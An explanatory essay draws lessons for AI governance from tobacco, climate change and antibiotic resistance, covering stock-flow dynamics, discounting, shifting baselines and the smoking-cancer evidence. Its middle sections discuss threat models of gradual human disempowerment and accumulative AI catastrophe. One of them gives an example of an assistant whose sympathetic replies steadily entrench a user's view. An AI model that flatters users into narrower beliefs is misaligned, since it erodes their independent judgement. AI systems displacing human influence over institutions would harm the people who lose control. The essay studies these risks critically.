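# Lessons for AI governance from slow, cumulative harms: climate change, antibiotic resistance and tobacco

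## What a slow, cumulative harm is, and why AI risk may be one

A slow, cumulative harm is damage that builds up over years from many small contributions, without a clear starting event. Examples include disease from smoking, climate warming and the spread of bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill. Millions of people and firms cause these harms, the injury comes long after the acts that caused it, and governments took decades to respond.

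Writing about the gravest risks of artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly concerned a sudden catastrophe caused by a very capable system. Since 2024, several researchers have argued that AI could also do grave damage gradually, through many uses and decisions, none of them decisive on its own. If they are right, the history of tobacco, carbon dioxide and antibiotics is relevant to AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company rules and treaties people use to try to steer the technology. How relevant it is depends on whether AI risk shares the features that made the older harms so hard to govern.

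### Stock, flow and delay

The amount of something that has accumulated is a stock, and the amount that people add to it each year is a flow. Carbon dioxide in the air is a stock; one year's emissions are a flow. Damage mostly follows the stock, whereas a law or a change of habit acts on the flow, and the two can move in opposite directions for a long time. In symbols:

S(t) = S(t − 1) + F(t) − R(t)

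Here S(t) is the stock at the end of year t, F(t) is what people add during that year, and R(t) is what decays or leaves through natural processes. The stock grows in any year when F is larger than R, even if F fell from the year before.

Suppose the environment contains 1,000 units of a pollutant, people add 40 units a year, and natural processes remove 20. A new policy then cuts the yearly addition by 2 more units each year, starting in year 1.

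| Year | Added | Removed | Net change | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 20 | +18 | 1,018 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | +10 | 1,070 |
| 9 | 22 | 20 | +2 | 1,090 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1,090 |
| 15 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 1,060 |
| 19 | 2 | 20 | −18 | 1,000 |

The policy works as designed from its first year, but the stock still rises for nine years. It begins to fall only in year 11, after additions have dropped by more than half, and returns to its starting level in year 19, when additions are 95% below their original level. Constant removal is a simplification, but it makes little difference here. If nature removed 2% of the stock each year instead, the peak would still come in year 9, at about 1,081 units. Someone who judged the policy in year 8 by the stock alone would call it a failure, while someone who looked only at the falling additions would think the problem was shrinking.

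Latency, the delay between exposure and visible harm, makes this worse. If injuries lag the stock by 20 years, they peak around year 30, two decades after the stock does. The delay also misleads people before they have any policy. If the stock had grown by 20 units a year for the previous two decades, the injuries doctors could count at the outset would reflect the 600 units of twenty years earlier, and the harm from another 400 units would be still to come.

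Responsibility for a slow, cumulative harm is also spread across many contributors, each of whom adds too little to cause the damage alone and usually too little for anyone to trace. This creates a collective-action problem, in which each person does best by carrying on even though everyone would be better off if all stopped. For example, if a million people each do something that is worth $1 to them but causes $3 of damage spread evenly across the group, each person's share of the damage from their own act is a tiny fraction of a cent. Anyone who stops alone therefore gives up $1 and saves almost nothing, but when everyone carries on, each person gains $1 and bears $3 of damage.

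### Creeping crises and focusing events

Governments often act after a sudden, visible shock that draws political attention to a problem, which political scientists call a focusing event. An oil spill, for example, has a date, a place and usually an owner. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilize interest groups, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. Birkland's book *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

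Slow harms often follow the pattern that *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021) calls a creeping crisis. This is a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, with smaller precursor events along the way. Attention to it comes and goes, and the authorities respond only partially or inadequately. An ordinary crisis has a recognisable beginning and end, and at first leaves little room for disagreement about what has happened. In a creeping crisis, people may know about the threat for years and still dispute whether it is a crisis.

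A creeping crisis therefore includes events, but none that everyone interprets in the same way. In the early 2000s, an antibiotic-resistant strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes infections in hospital patients, appeared in scattered outbreaks in New York. It appeared in a patient in France in 2005, and in 2006 it spread rapidly through Israel's health system, where the ministry of health had no mechanism for detecting it. Specialists in Israel organised a response, but elsewhere such an outbreak could be mistaken for a local hospital problem. Alina Engström, whose chapter in the book recounts the episode, finds that public attention to resistance rises only occasionally, and not always after an outbreak.

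Boin and colleagues give several reasons why authorities hold back. Governments have some professionals who monitor agreed risks and others who manage full-blown crises, but neither group is responsible for creeping crises. A government that acts early can lose legitimacy if the problem then fades by itself. And the threat often grows inside something that people depend on, such as an energy system or a cheap medicine, so dealing with it means giving up a present benefit.

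The definition of a creeping crisis includes an inadequate response, so a slow threat that governments handled well does not count as one. The concept therefore helps explain how neglect happens, but it cannot show that slow harms are generally neglected. The control of ozone-depleting chemicals is a well-known counterexample.

### Tobacco, climate change and antibiotic resistance

Tobacco's harm builds up in each smoker's body over years of exposure, and the number of long-term smokers builds up in the population. Manufacturers make and promote tobacco, and smokers buy it, many after nicotine has made it hard to stop. Smokers suffer most of the resulting disease, and people who breathe their smoke suffer some of it. The cancers typically appear decades after the first cigarette. The collective-action problem is weaker than for pollution because the person who smokes is usually the one who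 falls ill.

Climate change fits the definition almost perfectly. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, mainly because people burn coal, oil and gas and clear forests. Part of what they emit today will still be there in several centuries. Almost everyone contributes, though in very unequal amounts. The harm affects people worldwide, including many who have emitted little and many who are not yet born. No emitter can trace a particular flood to their own emissions, and for a long time nobody else could either.

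Antibiotic resistance accumulates in populations of bacteria because each use of a drug favours the strains that survive it. The same process depletes the stock of working drugs. In her chapter for Boin and colleagues, Engström reports that scientists discovered no new class of antibacterial drug between 1987 and 2011. Patients who take antibiotics, doctors who prescribe them and farmers who give them to livestock all add to the problem, which harms other patients, often years later and in another country. Engström follows one gene, which protects bacteria against a last-resort antibiotic, from a patient in India in 2007 to the surface water of Indian cities in 2010 and, within another three years, to the High Arctic. Her figures of 700,000 deaths a year, and possibly 10 million a year by 2050, come from a 2016 review and are best treated as early estimates.

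### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) is the most explicit philosophical statement of the claim that AI may cause slow, cumulative harm, as climate change, antibiotic resistance and tobacco do. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. Discussion of such risks from AI has usually assumed what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) causes an abrupt catastrophe on a very large scale. Toby Ord, a philosopher she quotes, defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event and expressly excludes combinations of events that are bad in sum, so his definition rules out a slow catastrophe.

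Kasirzadeh also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions from AI build up, each leaving society less able to absorb the next, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions come from many ordinary AI systems instead of one superintelligence. They spread through particular clusters of institutions, whereas a superintelligence could reach everything at once.

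She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then AI-made falsehoods have ruined public debate, household devices have become entry points for criminals, surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this is fatal. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe any official source, governments fail to co-ordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. In her account, the attack is only the trigger, even though it looks decisive, and it succeeds because of the earlier damage.

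Kasirzadeh compares the structure of accumulative AI risk with that of greenhouse gas emissions, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible. The comparison holds for how the harm builds up but is weaker on measurement, because carbon dioxide is measured in tonnes and resilience has no unit. She leaves the question of where the critical thresholds lie to other work. To the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, she replies that the complexity is real and is a reason for better monitoring and simulations. Until someone does that research, nobody can say how close the accumulated harm is to a critical threshold.

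She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel quickly around the world, but much weaker evidence that one can cause irreversible collapse, since most of what it disrupted recovered.

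### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, dispense with the trigger. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions. No AI system needs to seek power for this to happen, and no sudden jump in ability is necessary. The argument has six steps:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, broadly serve what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
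2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate human acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' own dependence on human labour and thought.
3. If AI makes the systems less dependent on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
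5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the rest.
6. If they drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that institutions need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. States likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and an official can refuse an order. The closest available test is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that a government that needs its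 citizens less is also less accountable to them. This evidence supports the argument only partially, because even an oil state needs human police and administrators.

Companies and states would allow this gradual loss of human influence because each step benefits whoever takes it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose ground to a rival that does not, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence and administration faces similar pressure from other states. This is the same collective-action problem, with human influence as the shared resource that everyone depletes. The counterpart to latency is a stage that Kulveit and colleagues describe as relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, so the ordinary statistics look excellent. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and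 raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable.

They argue that institutions can use their influence over one another for any purpose, not only as a check. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but they point out that the tobacco industry also campaigned for several decades to shape both government policy and cultural attitudes. Fixing a weakness in one institution may also shift it to another. If a government taxes AI profits and distributes the money, citizens keep their incomes but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

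If we treat each task delegated to AI as a small addition, the stock is the influence that people have lost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure it, such as the share of national output that goes to AI rather than to labour or capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the complexity of legislation. Nobody yet collects some of these statistics. It is also unclear which delegations to count. A doctor who checks a diagnosis with an AI system may gain control by doing so, and Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question.

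### Trajectory neglect

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) makes a more modest version of the claim. It covers harm from repeated everyday use, which need not threaten civilisation. It uses the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. In one example, a person repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the replies may confirm one interpretation until the person finds it hard to consider another.

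Such a harm is hard to see, for reasons familiar from slow pollution. A gradual loss of independent judgement leaves no record comparable to a dangerous answer, which can be copied and inspected. The cause is also hard to establish, because an isolated user may have become isolated through using the assistant or may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Measuring the harm requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a period, and an average over all users can hide a group that suffers. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that passing a test of sampled outputs does not show that a system is safe for sustained use.

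The conclusion follows whether or not sustained use turns out to be harmful. Li and colleagues use social media as a guide to what researchers should measure, not as proof that chatbots have the same effects. The AI studies they cite are short, and their results are mixed. In one, three weeks of interaction with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. A four-week randomised study of chatbot use found no significant effect of the conditions that the researchers assigned, although people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. Heavier use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Studies of AI companions have found brief reductions in loneliness. A few weeks is also very little time to look for an effect that builds up over years.

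### The objection that societies fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička treats Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues as representatives of gradual scenarios in general, and accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology advances and society merely receives it. He describes social mechanisms that could divert such a trajectory. People act on their interpretation of a technology as much as on its actual effects, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail. They also organise, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers in the United States went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries differ in their laws and institutions, so AI will spread at different speeds and on different terms in the European Union,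 China and the United States. Individuals form attachments to AI companions, and they also resent whatever seems to limit their freedom.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's expectation of very advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before such AI exists. A prediction that AI will disempower people could then turn out false because it led them to resist.

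Jedlička's criticism does not challenge most of the first half of the disempowerment argument. He does not dispute that institutions serve people partly because they need people, or that replacing people would weaken that tie. He questions whether drift in one system would spread to all of them and then lead to a worldwide, permanent loss. He also questions the assumption, in Kasirzadeh's version, that accumulating disruptions wear out society's ability to correct itself. He argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse.

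That last point goes too far. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution as checks on the state, and argue that AI-equipped security forces could predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect. But Jedlička is right that they treat open conflict only briefly, and their argument about security forces is conjecture, since the technology may not work as they fear.

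A defender has a better reply, which concerns timing. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. If resistance gets its strength from firms' and states' dependence on people, then it is strongest early, when the loss is small and rising incomes may hide it, and weakest later, when the loss is plain. Jedlička's precedents do not remove this worry. He concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived and that a failed uprising can entrench the existing order for decades. He also grants that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before resistance erupts, and that past success in escaping technological traps does not guarantee escape from the next one.

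The differences between countries are harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erase them, because countries that give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence would fall behind. The most powerful economies might then be those whose people had lost the most influence. This argument holds only if handing decisions to AI brings a large and lasting advantage over using AI under human direction, which they assert but do not measure. If the advantage is modest, some societies could accept forgoing it to keep people in charge, and the loss of influence would be neither worldwide nor permanent, even if it were severe in places.

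A harm that builds up as a stock can also keep growing while society responds to it, if the response is too small or too late to bring additions below removals. Jedlička himself mentions fossil fuels and climate change as a risk that people understood only after the technology was deeply entrenched. Protest, regulation and international negotiation have followed, but the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air has kept rising.

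## Why gradual damage is undervalued

People neglect slow harms either because they deliberately give little weight to damage far in the future or because they don't notice that anything is changing. Anyone who thinks the first is a mistake can argue that the government should give future damage more weight in its calculations, but if nobody has noticed the change, there may be no calculation to correct. Climate researchers have studied both causes, and the first explains little about why people neglect AI harms that might arrive within a few years.

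### The Ramsey formula

Economists compare sums of money in different years by converting them to present values. In the example that *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives, someone who borrows £100 at 3% interest owes £103 a year later, so at a discount rate of 3% the two sums have the same present value. In general, damage D that occurs in t years has a present value of

D / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits shrink. Because t is an exponent, a small difference in r matters enormously over a century.

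For projects that affect later generations, many governments start from a formula that Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and philosopher, published in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, meaning how much less a person's welfare counts only because that person lives later. If δ is zero, every generation counts equally. The variable g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. The product ηg therefore discounts future losses because the people who bear them are expected to be better off than we are.

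The *Stern Review*, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Stern held that later generations matter as much as the present one, and the 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity dies out first. The American economist William Nordhaus used a δ of 3%, which would raise the rate to 4.3% if Stern's other values stayed the same.

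The 4.3% figure shows the effect of changing δ alone and is not Nordhaus's published rate. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts his long-term rate at 4.5%, and the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, gives 5.5% for his baseline. The table applies several rates to damage of $1 trillion.

| Discount rate | Present value if the damage comes in 100 years | Present value if it comes in 5 years |
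|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $249 billion | $933 billion |
| 2% | $138 billion | $906 billion |
| 4.3% | $15 billion | $810 billion |
| 7% | $1.2 billion | $713 billion |

A government that discounts future harm at 1.4% a year should be willing to spend up to $249 billion today to prevent $1 trillion of damage a century from now. A government that discounts at 4.3% should spend no more than $15 billion, about a seventeenth as much, even though both agree on what will happen and how bad it will be.

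### The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, agreed with Stern that emitting carbon should cost more, but not by as much as Stern concluded. He traced Stern's case for deep, immediate cuts to the low value of δ. To show this, he ran DICE, his model of the climate and the world economy, which finds the carbon price that best balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. With his usual assumptions, the price for 2005 was about $17 per ton of carbon. When he changed only δ, to 0.1%, the price rose to $159. A ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, the unit used in more recent estimates.

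Nordhaus argued that economists cannot choose δ and η independently if they want a model to match what people do. Suppose capital earns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%. If η is 1, the formula requires a δ of 3%, and if δ is zero, it requires an η of 2.5. So in a third run he kept Stern's δ but raised η to 2.25, which brought the model back into line with real interest rates and savings. The carbon price fell to just under $20. Equal concern for future generations is therefore not enough to justify rapid early cuts. Someone with that concern can also care so much about inequality that they hesitate to ask the present generation to sacrifice for a much richer one.

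How much richer future people will be depends on the forecast. On the Review's own growth figures, average consumption would rise from about $7,600 a person in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200, and the worst damage that Nordhaus considered would reduce the 2200 figure to $81,000. He also imagined a flaw in the climate system that costs 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, on the Review's assumptions, people today should pay about $7 trillion, or 15% of a year's world consumption, to remove it. The result looks absurd, but it follows from the formula. The loss is a fixed share of a growing economy, so its growth cancels the ηg term and only the 0.1% pure time discount rate reduces its present value.

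These examples show that a near-zero δ has consequences few people would accept in every case. But market interest rates are a questionable guide to what one generation owes another, since they come from trades among people alive today, and the people of 2200 have no say in them. Ramsey himself thought it "ethically indefensible" to give later generations less weight. Future growth is also only a forecast. If climate damage made people poorer by 1% a year, Stern's formula would give a discount rate of −0.9%, and future losses would count for more than present ones. Even with an average of $81,000, some people may be both poor and badly harmed.

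Economists disagree about discount rates partly because they use the term for two different things. In *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation*, Goulder and Williams (2012) distinguish an ethical rate, used to judge whether a policy increases welfare over time, from a financial rate, which reflects what other investments would earn. They add that both should fall as the time horizon lengthens, because nobody knows the right values. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's low rate but stressed how unsure economists are about which rate to use.

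The table shows why uncertainty about the discount rate gives more weight to damage in the distant future. If 1.4% and 4.3% are equally likely to be correct, the expected present value of the damage in 100 years is $132 billion, halfway between $249 billion and $15 billion. A single rate of about 2.05%, well below the midpoint of 2.85%, gives the same value. For damage in five years, the equivalent rate is 2.8%, so the uncertainty hardly matters.

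### What experts recommend and what the United States does

Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on discounting. The median recommended discount rate was 2% and the mean 2.3%, with answers from 0 to 10%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, but respondents disagreed about the components of the rate. The most common value for δ, the rate of pure time preference, was zero, but the mean was 1.1%. Most respondents also recommended a rate different from the one the simple Ramsey formula gave for their own inputs. Many wanted to allow for uncertainty, or for duties to later generations that the formula leaves out.

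Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers, who might be expected to give the future more weight, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. The philosophers' mean discount rate was 2.27%, identical to the economists', and all but one of those who gave a range accepted 2%. This agreement is suggestive, but only 29 philosophers took part and only 15 gave numbers. In a climate model, the median view in either profession implied a cost of slightly more than $200 for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The experts' preferred rate of 2% therefore supports strong climate policy, even though it reduces the value of damage a century away by 86%.

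That cost per ton is the social cost of carbon, the present value of all the damage one more ton will do. US federal agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Nesje and colleagues report that in the first Trump administration's recalculation, the estimate fell sevenfold when the discount rate rose from 3% to 7%, and that New York State's estimate rose from $40 to $125 when the state lowered its rate from 3% to 2%. The Biden administration's value was $190 (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*).

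The second Trump administration has mostly stopped estimating the social cost of carbon. In January 2025 the Transportation Department barred its staff from using the estimates, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon, Reverts to 2003 Circular A-4* (2025). In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, extended the policy across the government. In his memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), he told agencies to limit their analysis of greenhouse gas emissions. Where a statute plainly requires a monetary estimate, agencies are to do the minimum and count only domestic effects. Clark expected such cases to be "few to none", the energy news service Argus Media reported.

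Clark's stated reason was uncertainty, including about whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. The economist Michael Greenstone, quoted by the journalist Lisa Friedman, replied that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. Uncertainty about a cost is a reason to publish a range. Leaving the cost out counts it as zero in the total, just as an infinite discount rate would.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since done something similar with ordinary air pollution. Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* reports that in January 2026 the agency stopped putting a money value on the illness and death avoided when fine particles and ozone fall, though it still counts what the rules cost industry. The agency says it continues to consider health in other ways. Its largest climate decision of the year, repealing its finding that greenhouse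 gases endanger the public, did not depend on valuation. *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the agency repealed the finding mainly because it now reads the law as giving it no authority over the global climate.

### Discounting and near-term AI risk

The last column of the table applies to AI harms within five years. Raising the discount rate from 1.4% to 4.3% cuts their present value by about 13%, from $933 billion to $810 billion. Even at 7%, more than 70% of the value remains. A government that ignores such a harm must therefore have some reason other than discounting, such as doubting that the harm will happen or expecting somebody else to deal with it. Politicians facing an election may discount the future far more heavily than any official rate implies, but arguing about δ will not change that.

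Discounting again matters somewhat more if the damage is permanent, as it would be in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A loss of $10 billion a year that begins in five years and never ends has a present value of about $676 billion at 1.4% and $197 billion at 4.3%. Most of the total comes from later years, and an early start does not reduce the discounting of those years. The formula also fits this case poorly because it assumes that people are better off when their consumption grows, but they could grow richer for a time while losing their influence over society.

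### Shifting baselines

The other cause of neglect, the shifting baseline, affects how people see the damage before anyone calculates anything. People judge whether conditions are normal by comparing them with a baseline. If that baseline comes from recent experience, it moves as conditions change, so each year looks only slightly different from normal, however much conditions have changed in total.

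Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast people's baseline for normal temperatures shifts. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county each week were about the weather. They compared these counts with how far local temperatures had departed from their 1981–1990 average, both in that week and over the previous 15 years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

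People posted more about the weather when cold weeks were unusually cold and when hot, humid weeks were unusually hot, but the effect faded with repetition. After a county had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, its residents no longer found the cold worth mentioning. People judged what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years. Remarks about heat faded even faster, but this estimate is less precise and becomes much weaker when the sample includes dry places.

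People might stop remarking on the cold because they have adapted to it. To check, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, so people were still suffering from conditions they had stopped talking about.

When people judge a stock against a moving baseline, they in effect see its recent growth instead of its total. If a quantity grows steadily and people compare it with its average level from two to eight years ago, they always see about five years' growth, whether it has been rising for ten years or a hundred. The pollutant discussed earlier, whose stock peaks at 1,090 units in year 9 of a new policy, had grown by 20 units a year for two decades before the policy. Just before the policy began, people would see 100 units more than they were used to. At the peak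 they would see only 34 more, and would conclude that the problem had shrunk by two-thirds when it was at its largest.

Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate-model runs of a future with very high emissions. Temperatures rose steeply through the century, but in 26% of years the weather would still have seemed cooler than normal. This is a projection of what people would find remarkable. They could still believe in climate change, which they also learn about from news and science. People can also notice heat without changing their minds. In a survey with 1,605 responses, *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that record-hot days made people rate the year's heat as slightly worse, with no detectable effect on their belief in climate change.

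### Showing a trend as yes or no

Gradual change may be easier to see when it is presented differently. In a preprint of *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 Americans a graph about a fictional town from 1939 to 2019. Some saw the average winter temperature each year, and others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen. Both kinds of graph had equally strong trends. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. With records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

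A second experiment, with 398 people, suggests why. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73% said the data contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither graph contained one, because the researchers had built in a constant rate of change. A statistical model for detecting abrupt shifts made the same error. In temperature data, a slow trend blends into ordinary year-to-year variation, whereas a run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones looks like a sudden shift.

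The method therefore works partly because many people mistakenly saw a sudden shift that was not there. The higher rating of the impact on the town may still be the more reasonable one, since there is no correct answer to how severe that impact was. Participants also saw eighty years of data at once, whereas people experience a trend one winter at a time. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the graphs led anyone to act, or whether people would get used to a lake that no longer froze.

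None of these experiments concerns AI, so it is a conjecture that people get used to AI advances as they do to unusual weather. Companies publicise new AI systems and release them on particular dates, so advances may be easier to notice than gradually warming winters. If the lake result carries over, people would pay more attention to a report that a system can now complete a named task than to a test score that has risen by a few points, and they might also see leaps where progress had been steady. The gradual loss of independent judgement that worries Li and colleagues has no such date or publicity, and users who compare themselves with how they were a few years ago would miss most of it. A proper test would track how quickly people stop remarking on a new AI ability and whether its effects on them also fade, which would mean that they had adapted and that their silence was harmless.

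## How scientific agreement was reached and how industries delayed it

A harm that people have grown used to can show up in death records. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. The first large studies linking the disease to smoking appeared in 1950, and a US government committee concluded in 1964 that smoking was a cause. Scientists spent part of those 14 years answering reasonable objections, but from 1954 cigarette companies also paid to prolong the debate.

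### Smoking and lung cancer: the first studies

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill considered better diagnosis, air pollution and smoking as explanations for the rise in lung cancer deaths. Better diagnosis could not fully explain the rise, because recorded deaths had increased as fast in rural districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities.

To test the other two, they ran a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients, and interviewers questioned 709 people with lung cancer and 709 patients of the same sex and age group who had other diseases. Among the 649 men in each group, 2 with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 with other diseases. Because nearly all the men smoked, it also helps to compare how much they smoked. Among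 the male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, about twice the share in the comparison group. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had just found a similar contrast among 605 men with the disease.

Studies of this kind rely on patients' memories and on a fair choice of comparison group. Doll and Hill interviewed 50 of their comparison patients again after six months or more, and found the answers inexact but good enough to show general trends. Other researchers, including some who thought the case against smoking was very strong, were still troubled by the choice of comparison group.

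Cohort studies avoided the problem of memory because researchers recorded people's habits first and then waited to see who fell ill. Doll and Hill followed British doctors, and Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 men for 44 months. In a later study, Hammond matched 36,975 heavy smokers with non-smokers of similar age, occupation, drinking habits and health. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that only the smoker died of lung cancer in 110 pairs and only the non-smoker in 12, a ratio of about 9.2.

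### Fisher's hidden factor and Cornfield's reply

Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, objected that people choose whether to smoke. If some gene made people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer, smokers would die of the disease more often even if cigarettes were harmless. Matching smokers with similar non-smokers in a cohort study cannot rule this out, because researchers can match people only on things they have measured. A randomised trial could, but it would mean assigning people to smoke for decades.

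In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, answered him by working out how strong the hidden factor would have to be. Suppose smoking does nothing, and the factor explains the whole difference. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have it. People with the factor get lung cancer with probability a, and people without it with a lower probability b. The risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers is then

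[b + p₁(a − b)] / [b + p₀(a − b)]

If b is zero, so that nobody gets the disease without the factor, this simplifies to p₁/p₀. If b is above zero, it adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, which moves the ratio closer to 1. The ratio of risks therefore cannot exceed p₁/p₀. To explain a ninefold risk, the factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it. If 12% of non-smokers had it, at least 108% of smokers would need to, which is impossible.

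Even a factor nine times as common among smokers would not fully explain a ninefold risk in any realistic case. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers had a factor that multiplied the risk by ten, smokers would get lung cancer only 4.8 times as often. The E-value, a more recent measure described in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), is the minimum strength the factor's links to smoking and to the disease would need if both were equally strong. For a ninefold risk, it is about 17.5. Cornfield and his colleagues pointed out that nobody had found or even suggested such a factor.

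Fisher was partly right. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a genetic variant, identified decades later, that affects both smoking behaviour and lung cancer. At a given level of smoking, the odds of lung cancer are about 1.7 times as high for people with two copies as for people with none. So even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, the variant would explain a ratio of only about 1.7. Allowing for chance, Hammond's ratio could be as low as 5, but that is still far more than the variant could explain.

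Cornfield's argument works best when the effect is large and researchers have already accounted for the obvious alternatives. Zhang and Small give two examples where these conditions were not met. In one study, pregnant women with a medium caffeine intake had 2.3 times the risk of a low-weight baby, but the true figure could have been as low as 1.1, so a weak hidden factor could explain the result. A later trial found no effect from switching to decaffeinated coffee. In another study, cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about five months longer than those who did not. This seemed a large effect, but the study had not accounted for how advanced the cancers were, and randomised trials found no benefit. Many of the effects researchers look for in AI users are likely to be closer in size to the caffeine result than to the smoking one, so Cornfield's argument will do much less to rule out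 a hidden factor.

Fisher's proposed gene also could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common, because human genes change little in a few decades, while smoking habits had changed a lot. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that this rise, more than anything else, led scientists to reject his hypothesis in the 1950s. A direct test, which compared identical twins of whom only one smoked, came in 1996, too late to affect the debate.

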